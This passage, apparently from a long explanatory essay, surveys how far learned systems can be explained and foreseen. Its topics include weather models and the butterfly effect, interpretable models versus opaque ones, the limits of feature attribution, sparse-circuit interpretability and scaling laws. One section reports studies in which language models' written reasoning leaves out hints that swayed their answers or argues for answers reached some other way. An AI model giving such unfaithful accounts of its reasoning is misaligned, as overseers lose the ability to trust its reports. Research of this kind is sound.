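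One possible reason for the success is that training data from the whole globe can include weather similar to a local record. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast, one of the learned systems they tested, predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, perhaps because similar weather had occurred elsewhere. Weather without precedent anywhere would be a harder test.

### Whether small errors grow as they should

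A system can also forecast well but be wrong about how far ahead it is possible to forecast. In Lorenz's equations, each thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same amount of time. In the atmosphere, however, smaller errors occur in smaller eddies, which change faster. Suppose an error takes a day to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large, half a day to spread between the next two sizes down, and so on. Even an infinitely small error would then reach the largest of these eddies in 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 days, and no improvement in measurement could extend that. Meteorologists call this limit the real butterfly effect.

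*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) tests for the butterfly effect with sets of forecasts whose starting points differ very slightly. In two physics-based models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, as theory predicts, but none of the learned systems tested reproduced this. Larger differences grew in much the same way in both kinds of system. Similarly, *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) finds that errors in learned forecasts double about every 33 to 37 hours, close to the classical estimates. Real measurement errors are far from infinitesimal, which may be why the missing effect reduces accuracy so little.

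Newer ensembles have the same gap. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) examined four of them, including the AIFS ensemble, and found that all reproduced the rapid early growth of small differences poorly. Three also failed to reproduce the known transfer of energy from small movements of air to large ones. The exception was NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with learned parts, although it had too little energy at medium scales. These failures matter little for everyday use of forecasts, but an agency that used such a system to estimate how much a better satellite network would extend forecasts could get far too optimistic an answer.

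### Whether prediction is enough

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman argued that statisticians should judge a method by its accuracy on held-out data and use whatever predicts best, even if nobody can interpret it. In his view, most statisticians assumed a simple model of how their data arose and then drew conclusions from its parameters. Such conclusions describe the model, so they may be wrong if the model represents nature poorly.

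He also pointed out that a simple model can give a false explanation. Five variables can be chosen from 30 in 142,506 ways, and many of the resulting formulas may fit almost equally well while implying that different variables matter. This problem, which also arises in the braking example, weakens the claim that a readable formula has found the mechanism, but it does not show that an unreadable network is any closer to finding it.

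Galit Shmueli, also a statistician, argued in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) that the two aims call for different models even when the data are the same. The expected error of a prediction has three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

No modeller can reduce the noise. Bias is the error from using the wrong form of model, and estimation variance is the error from fitting its parameters to limited data. A modeller who wants to explain tries to remove the bias, while one who wants to predict minimises the combined error from bias and variance, which a false model sometimes does better than the true one.

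Suppose a farm's wheat yield depends strongly on rain and slightly on sunshine, and a typical variation in sunshine changes the yield by 0.5 units. Leaving sunshine out of the model adds a squared bias of 0.5² = 0.25 to the expected squared prediction error. Including it means estimating one more parameter, which adds roughly σ²/n, where σ is the size of the noise and n is the number of farms. With σ = 5 and 50 farms, that is 25/50 = 0.5, so the model that wrongly ignores sunshine predicts better. With 1,000 farms it is 0.025, so the true model predicts better. Good prediction is therefore weak evidence of a true mechanism when data are scarce. More data reduce this problem, but data of the same kind still do not show what happens outside their range.

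The computer scientist Judea Pearl raises a different objection, that data cannot answer questions about causes without a model of how the data arose. Suppose that on 100 days it rains on 30, and the soil is wet on 27 of those and on 3 of the dry days. Wet soil then predicts rain well, since it rained on 27 of the 30 days with wet soil, or 90%. A model in which rain wets the soil and a model in which wet soil causes rain can both reproduce these figures exactly. But if a farmer waters the field every day, the first model predicts rain on 30% of days and the second on 90%. Further counts of rainy days and wet fields could not decide between them. The farmer needs an experiment or outside knowledge, and even interpreting an experiment requires some assumptions about causes.

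Pearl's objection matters less for the weather forecast itself, because nobody reading it intends to change the atmosphere. Breiman's standard works well for forecasting as long as conditions resemble those in the tests. It fails when people want to intervene, or when an upgrade changes the analysis. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, the philosopher Emanuele Ratti (2026) argues that scientists who cannot follow a network's internal workings may still control other important parts of the process. ECMWF's repair partly supports him, because its staff found the false link and reduced the weight that produced it, but only after the rain had appeared in the forecasts.

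Others see learned systems as a source of new explanations. Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, suggest that a machine could remain a black box if its output were a mathematical theory, which scientists could test like any other. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, want to extract mechanisms from systems that already predict well. One tool is *sparse regression*, which starts from a list of candidate terms and looks for the fewest that describe the data. Three variables give ten candidates up to squares and products (1, x, y, z, x², xy and so on), so three equations have thirty possible coefficients, of which only seven are nonzero in Lorenz's equations. Vinuesa and colleagues report that such methods have already produced new, readable models of turbulent fluids and plasmas.

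They accept that the simpler law may at first predict less well. They mistakenly cite Kepler's ellipses as less accurate than Ptolemy's system, when Kepler's tables were much more accurate. Galileo's law of falling bodies, which they also cite, is a better example because it ignores air resistance and so predicts the fall of a feather badly.

Extracting a mechanism from a network also requires that the network has learned it, which the orbit transformer apparently had not. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar search did recover Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits, but that network's designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

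## What it costs to explain a learned system

ECMWF's staff had to investigate to find out that soil moisture was causing the false rain, because nobody can read such a link off a network's parameters. Developers who want reasons from a learned system can train an *interpretable model*, such as a short decision tree, which is simple enough for people to follow directly but may be less accurate. The other option is to train whatever predicts best and add a *post hoc explanation*, an account of an output that a separate method or the system itself produces afterwards. This doesn't affect accuracy, but the account may be wrong. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what the system actually computed. It is hardly an issue for interpretable models, because people can follow the computation itself.

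### Rudin's case for interpretable models

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Its formula is secret. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin compares it with three rules that an algorithm learned from court records. They predict an arrest within two years for a man aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone of any age with more than three. They predict no arrest for anyone else. The rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can check them in a few seconds.

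Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use models like this for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain opaque ones. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) set out her main reason in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. For most tasks, many different models predict almost equally well, and such a large set typically includes at least one simple model. This set of models is called the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

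Noise makes the set larger. On 1,000 test cases, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it's hard to tell apart models that differ by a point or two. Noise can even favour the simpler model, as it did in the wheat example.

The argument assumes that the set contains a simple model for typical tasks, but nothing guarantees this. It also applies only to explaining the system, not the behavior it predicts. Breiman had already pointed out that equally accurate formulas can imply that different variables matter, so a defendant can learn from the three rules why the prediction came out as it did, but very little about why people reoffend.

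### How much accuracy interpretable models lose

Candelon, Evgeniou, Martens and colleagues tested the claim on 90 datasets, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. They limited their decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions to seven elements, on the theory that people can hold about seven things in mind. They compared the best of these with the best of several opaque models, including neural networks and random forests, which can combine thousands of decision trees.

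INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports that a simple model could replace an opaque one on almost 70% of the datasets without sacrificing accuracy. In the detailed results, however, the best opaque model beat the best simple one on 62 of the 90 datasets (69%). Both statements can be true only if small losses in accuracy are ignored. Most of the losses were small, but a few were very large, and the simple model won by a wide margin on a few other datasets. The researchers also chose the best model in each group by its score on the test data, which favours the opaque group because it had more models, so the true gap is probably a little smaller.

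They also trained simple models to imitate the best opaque model's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes. On average, these models were slightly more accurate than simple models trained on the outcomes, possibly because the opaque model had filtered out some of the noise.

A developer can't easily tell in advance which simple method to use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 tabular datasets. Explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each feature, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were usually the best at predicting a number. No method led consistently for yes-or-no outcomes, and the characteristics of a dataset did little to indicate which method would do best. Methods that search for a very compact model also took much longer to train, which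 the researchers call an "interpretability tax". The developer spends that extra time once, whereas a loss of accuracy affects everyone the model is used on.

In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz point out that a real trade-off requires both conflicting aims and a hard choice, where neither option is better in every respect that matters. They argue that the choice often stops being hard once people specify what the model is for. Someone who only wants to know whether to take an umbrella loses nothing by using an opaque forecast. A court that has to justify a sentence gains little from an extra point of accuracy if nobody can defend the reasoning.

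### Why tables are the easy case

All of these comparisons used tables whose columns mean something to people, such as age, income or number of prior offences. People had defined these features before the learning started. The colour values in a photograph mean nothing on their own, and a tree limited to seven elements could use at most seven of the millions of values in a picture of a lorry. If the camera moved slightly to one side, the same seven positions in the picture would show the road instead.

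Language has the same problem, since what a word contributes depends on the words around it. Crook and colleagues note that researchers spent decades designing features by hand for images and text, and that networks that learned their own features then did far better. They conclude that some domains probably contain patterns too complex for simple models to use. This history is a good reason not to extrapolate from 90 tables to images and text, though it doesn't prove that a simple model is impossible there. Evgeniou and Martens agree that opaque models may sometimes be the only feasible option for images and for generative AI.

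Rudin calls a model interpretable, whatever its size, if its form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. Her group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. When they label a bird, they also show the stored beak or wing that the bird's own resembled. However, a neural network still computes the resemblance, which leaves part of the system unexplained.

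### Dividing an output among its inputs

*Feature attribution* is a common kind of post hoc explanation. It gives each input feature a share of the credit or blame for an output. Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants on income and debt:

| | Average debt | This applicant's debt |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | 50 | 40 |
| This applicant's income | 70 | 54 |

The applicant scores 54, four points above the average applicant's 50. One way to divide the four points between income and debt is to start from the average applicant and change one feature at a time. Changing income adds 20 points if done first and 14 if done after debt, so income's share is the average, +17. Changing debt subtracts 10 points if done first and 16 if done second, so debt's share is −13. The shares add up to +4. SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, does this for any number of features and usually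 averages over many comparison cases from the training data.

It doesn't follow that this applicant would score higher with more income, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its shares add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the comparison cases. It is *linear* if, when the model merely adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

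Two simple models show the problem. Each adds a number of points for income to a number of points for debt, and they differ only in the points for income:

| Income | 30,000 (average) | 38,000 | 40,000 (this applicant) | 42,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in model A | 0 | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| Points in model B | 0 | 20 | 17 | 14 |

Linearity lets us consider the income points alone, and completeness then requires their share to be 17 − 0 = 17 in both models. But an applicant who earns 2,000 more gains three points in model A and loses three in model B, so someone who sees only the +17 can't tell which model the bank uses.

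The general theorem has two conditions. The model must come from a family, such as ordinary neural networks, that is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off. The comparison cases must also include some outside the range of changes that the applicant is asking about. Under these conditions, no test based on such attributions can guarantee better results than guessing. If a test is guaranteed to detect a harmful feature 90% of the time, then for some model it will wrongly flag a harmless one at least 90% of the time. The same limit applies to testing whether a network uses an irrelevant feature, such as a hospital's stamp on an X-ray.

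A theorem about the worst-case model may not matter in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, simpler methods that consider only small changes to the input being explained sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image test was harsh, though, because it scored single pixels, whereas people use heat maps to look at whole regions.

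The theorems still allow reliable attributions for linear models, and the slope of a model's output still correctly describes very small changes. We can also query the model directly instead of using attributions. Suppose we know a limit on how fast its output can change, and want to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random trials detect this with over 90% probability for one feature. For ten features changed together, it takes about 20,000 trials. Each extra feature multiplies the number of trials by about 2.5, so this method is practical for a loan application but not for a photograph.

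Rudin's observation that many models can be equally good points to a separate difficulty. Suppose income and rent rise and fall together, so that a model using only income predicts as well as one using only rent. A faithful ranking of features puts income first for one model and rent first for the other. A stable ranking stays the same if the bank retrains and gets the other model. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unordered. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves this in general for correlated features, in a four-line argument verified by the proof checker Lean.

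Rudin sees results like these as a reason to abandon post hoc explanation. Crook and colleagues reply that methods differ and that researchers can check them. One check is to scramble a network's parameters and see whether the heat map changes, since a map that stays the same can't be explaining the network. Grad-CAM passed this check, and Guided Backpropagation failed. They add that a partial explanation can still expose a fault. If a heat map highlights the hospital's stamp, that is enough to alert doctors to the problem, even if the map leaves out minor influences.

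### Reasons that language models give

A language model can explain itself in words with little extra computation, and the explanation is often convincing. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how faithful such explanations are. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The unfaithful accounts were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

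Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions without hints, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, so at least one argument justified an answer the model had reached some other way. This happened in 13% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and in 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first.

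Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks very unfaithful in one study and almost perfectly faithful in the other. The two percentages measure different things, and neither is a general rate of faithfulness. Someone who wants to rely on a model's stated reasons has to test whether those reasons mention the kind of influence that matters, such as an applicant's sex in a hiring decision. These models are also several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models leave something out of their stated reasons.

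### Training a network people can take apart

Researchers can try to explain a network's outputs from its parameters instead of asking the network to explain them. This is very hard in an ordinary network because a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things and almost every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models with most of these connections missing.

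A *weight* is a parameter that sets how strongly one unit of a network affects another. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the others to zero. It starts with all the weights and reduces the number it keeps over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remains.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model must close quoted text with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, an algorithm removes as many units as it can by freezing them at their average activity, as long as the model still gives the right answer a probability of roughly 86%. The remaining units form a *circuit*. Its size is the number of nonzero weights connecting them, and the researchers average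 this over the 20 tasks.

The sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of the ordinary model's when both predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One unit detects an opening mark, another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, and a later part of the network copies that value to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute this average, and predicted that the model would then close a nested list with too few brackets. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new cases is better evidence for an explanation than a clear diagram of it. But each of the three circuits they studied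 closely took a researcher about a day, and a beginner at programming would find the tasks trivial.

In sparse models with a fixed total number of weights, capability trades off against interpretability, because setting more weights to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, because the same connections are spread over more units and each unit has fewer of them. Developers can therefore make a model more interpretable by making it larger instead of less accurate, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. At that rate, a model that normally costs $10 million to train would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. The November 2026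 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that it is still hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Cheaper versions

Follow-up work has looked for a better trade-off. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on children's stories, keeping all the weights but letting only a few neurons be active at once. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe what activates a neuron and then use only that description to pick out other passages that activate it. Guessing would score 0.5.

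| Model | Neurons in each layer | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, equally good at prediction | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, equally wide | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192, at most 8 active at once | 0.866 |

Here the price of the higher score is eight times as many neurons. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that the prediction error is roughly

1.7 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

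where M measures the width of the layers and K is the number of neurons allowed to be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 therefore requires layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the error the same. This is much more encouraging than a factor of 100, but the models had only five layers and a child's vocabulary, and nobody knows whether the formula holds for large ones.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a table of weights from an existing network as the product of two tables that are mostly zeros, instead of training a sparse model. This used less than 1% of the data that competing methods need and produced smaller circuits. It worked for a single table of weights in a model with 27 billion parameters and, after some further training, for all 48 main tables in GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model.

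Even in sparse models, most individual weights remain unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short rule for when a given weight matters. They switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied and checked whether new text came out much as before. A rule held up reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones.

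### Neat circuits that misdescribe the network

A small circuit that gives the right answers may not be the one the network uses. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with stories instead of code and again found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. He then used the algorithm to search for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found one with about 30 units and over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten units. The network was unlikely to have learned the nonsense task, so the algorithm had apparently assembled the circuit from units learned for other purposes.

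Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. In the examples given to the algorithm, the two people were always of opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many circuits apparently did this, because they got nearly every sentence wrong when both people were the same sex. The full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in such sentences, so it must have worked differently.

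Drori blames the circuit-extraction algorithm, not sparse training. He also removed units by setting them to zero instead of to their average, which gives smaller circuits but may make them less faithful. The problem also occurs outside sparse models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests a popular tool for tracing computations in ordinary language models on a toy network whose workings are known. The tool can represent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step shortcuts, which reproduces the network's answers but hides how it got them.

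In both cases, researchers had rewarded the method for finding a simple description that matched the outputs. Many mechanisms can produce the same outputs, as with the orbit network's forecasts, so an explanation has to pass tests on cases that weren't used to choose it.

### A legal right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk AI systems contribute to decisions that seriously affect them. They can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and the main elements of the decision.

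Edward Lee thinks enforcing such a right would be a mistake. A complete account of a large network's output would list a vast number of arithmetic steps, and theorems limit how much some such accounts can be shortened. Companies will therefore supply something short and convincing. When Lee and a visiting researcher gave ChatGPT legal cases and asked it to justify various possible decisions, in most cases it could argue convincingly for any of them. He expects that enforcing the right would lead companies to train models specifically to produce such justifications, which would make decisions harder to contest.

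His experiment shows that a persuasive explanation isn't necessarily a faithful one, and the hint studies support him. But an auditor can rerun a computer system's decision with one fact changed, which isn't possible with a human banker. If a bank says it refused a loan because of the applicant's debts, the auditor can lower the debts in the application and run the model again. If the model still refuses, debt was not the whole reason. If it approves the loan once the auditor also changes the postcode, the bank left out something important. How persuasive the explanation sounds doesn't affect the result of this test. For some small networks, there are also methods that can prove that the cited facts determine the outcome.

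The reply works only if someone has access to the model and time to test it. A rejected applicant usually has neither, and Article 86 requires explanations to be clear and meaningful but doesn't require anyone to test them. A bank that decides from a table of facts can avoid most of the problem by using a short scoring rule that applicants can work through themselves. If the bank has a language model read their letters and bank statements, no such rule exists, and the usefulness of the right to an explanation depends on how well the explanation has been tested.

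## Foreseeing what a learned system will do

A loan applicant who has the bank's scoring rule can work out the bank's answer before applying. Nobody can work out a language model's answer by hand in this way. People can run the model on a question to see its answer, but this covers only the questions they thought of asking in advance. For all other questions, they have to judge from the model's past performance.

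Past results predict totals much better than they predict single answers. If a model got 90% of a large test right, it will probably get about 900 of the next 1,000 similar questions right, and statisticians can put limits on how far off that figure is likely to be. But a nurse with one question about a drug dose can't tell from the 90% figure whether the model will get hers wrong.

### Scaling laws

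Developers can forecast a language model's *loss* very well. The model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss on a text, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of 0. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's own code, which OpenAI keeps out of training. The typical p was therefore e^(−0.99), or 37%, for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4.

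A *scaling law* is a formula for how the loss falls as developers enlarge the model and its training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. Both fractions are *power laws*. Multiplying N by ten divides 406/N^0.34 by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, however large N was to begin with. The 1.69 is a floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next.

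With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times as much computation and gives 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in computation gives 1.75, so the second increase uses far more computation than the first but lowers the result by half as much.

Such formulas can predict loss for models far larger than those they were fitted to. Shortly after OpenAI began training GPT-4, it accurately forecast the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. The floor is harder to estimate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the same kind of formula to DeepMind's data, which they read off a published plot, and got a floor of 1.82. By their fit, no model of any size could reach the loss of 1.81 in the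 example above. OpenAI does not know the floor for its own code either.

### The break in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, plotted the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 against their release dates. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. A fall to that level from GPT-4's 0.91 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

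A scaling law doesn't predict this acceleration. If developers increase computation by the same factor every year, the formula gives a smaller improvement each year. But its constants describe one training method, and a better method changes them. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation, although AI has already helped design its most recent models.

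In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the faster progress in 2026 has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If that is right, the slow period before 2026 was the unusual one, and extrapolating the new rate would be as risky as extrapolating the old one.

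The measurement method may also exaggerate the contrast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for the new tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer divides the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so the loss per token rises by 11% even though the model is no worse. This could have hidden some of the earlier progress, but it can't explain the steep fall in 2026, because the tokenizer changed two years earlier.

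Better methods also make computing power a poorer guide to future models. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and that its co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms. A developer that has chosen a method can forecast its next model's loss from small trial runs, but can't tell from them when someone will find a better method.

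### What the loss leaves open

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not say what the model will be able to do. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic was the first author of an influential 2020 paper on scaling laws. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that the loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for solving problems. He compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks:

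| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

These figures appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4.5 ranks first of the four models by loss but only third in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. The effect also appears outside OpenAI. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed loss rises about 52% as fast as the best such models improve.

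Average loss can also hide large changes in specific abilities. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the result of a sum, and a model learns arithmetic, so its loss on those tokens drops from 3 to 0.1. The probability it typically gives the right result rises from 5% to 90%, but its overall loss falls by only 0.0029, about as much as OpenAI's models used to improve in seven weeks.

A steady improvement can also look sudden. If a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row and the model gets each right with probability p, it succeeds with probability p²⁰. That is 12% when p is 0.90, 36% when p is 0.95 and 82% when p is 0.99. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many apparently abrupt new abilities are smooth improvements measured with an all-or-nothing score.

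Their argument suggests that developers could forecast success on a task by tracking p in small models, and sometimes they can. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on part of a programming test from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. But the trend reversed on another task, in which models had to judge whether a bet had been wise after being told how it happened to turn out. Larger models had been getting worse at this, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

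To forecast p for a task, someone must also have thought of the task. OpenAI says it was not at all clear beforehand that abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity would appear at the losses where they did. It expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

Measures of ability also do not all follow the same trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of its four metrics sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was based on WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under these restrictions.

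### Which answers a model will get wrong

People who can't predict each of a model's answers might still hope to find questions so easy that it never gets them wrong. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for such questions in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested three families of models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting text, and graded each question by how hard people would find it. For addition, they measured difficulty by the number of carried digits.

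The models' success rate fell as questions got harder, so people's expectations were right on average. But the larger and more heavily trained models improved mainly on hard questions and still made mistakes on easy ones. Earlier models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, whereas later ones tended to give a plausible wrong answer. People who checked the answers accepted roughly 10–40% of the wrong ones as correct. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so these error rates are out of date.

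A better model can disappoint people more often, depending on what they use it for. Suppose people trust a weak model with only 20 questions and it gets 19 right. They then trust a stronger one with 100 questions, and it gets 90 right. The stronger model can do far more, but accuracy in use has dropped from 95% to 90% and mistakes have risen from one to ten. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, found evidence of this pattern. They collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another across 79 tasks. People generalise in consistent ways, which seem to suit other people better than language models. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them.

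Asking a model how well it will perform is unreliable. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examines models that estimate unknown facts in a table from known ones. The models' ratings of their own skill predicted success comparatively poorly, and their accuracy varied widely between tasks on the same table. A company that checks how well a model predicts people's incomes therefore learns little about how well it predicts their health, even for the same people.

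Zhou and a larger group have since proposed a more systematic method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). It has three steps:

1. Rate every question on 18 scales, such as quantitative reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how much searching it takes to find the relevant details. A rating of 0 means that the question makes no such demand, and the top rating is 5 or more.
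2. Give the model the questions and work out its ability on each scale, which is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.
3. Fit a predictor that takes the ratings of a new question and gives the probability that this model will answer it correctly.

GPT-4o assigns the ratings using a written rubric for each scale. They cover 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). If a question is rated low for knowledge and high for quantitative reasoning, the predictor would give a good chance of success to a model that is strong in reasoning but weak in knowledge. People can follow the reason for that forecast, which they couldn't do if a second neural network had made it.

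The explainable method predicted success better than opaque predictors based on the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks it had not been trained on. *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* (Microsoft Research, 2025) reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model would succeed. How good that is depends on how often the models succeed. If a model gets 80% of the questions right, always predicting success is 80% accurate, and a predictor with 88% accuracy makes only two-fifths fewer errors than that.

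Later work has adapted the scales for other purposes. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to choose a small set of questions that can stand in for a whole benchmark. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) recalibrates them to estimated success rates for the world's population, so that a level reflects how many people could do the task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* covers what models tend to do as well as what they can do. A model that can follow an instruction may still ignore it, which a profile of its abilities does not predict.

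Some of the remaining uncertainty is deliberate, because chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability. The same question can therefore get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Tiny differences between inputs also cause some of the uncertainty, and adversarial examples are the extreme case.

### Whether explanations help people foresee outputs

People who understand how a model works ought to be better at predicting what it will do. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a model that multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw the weights or didn't. For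 each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

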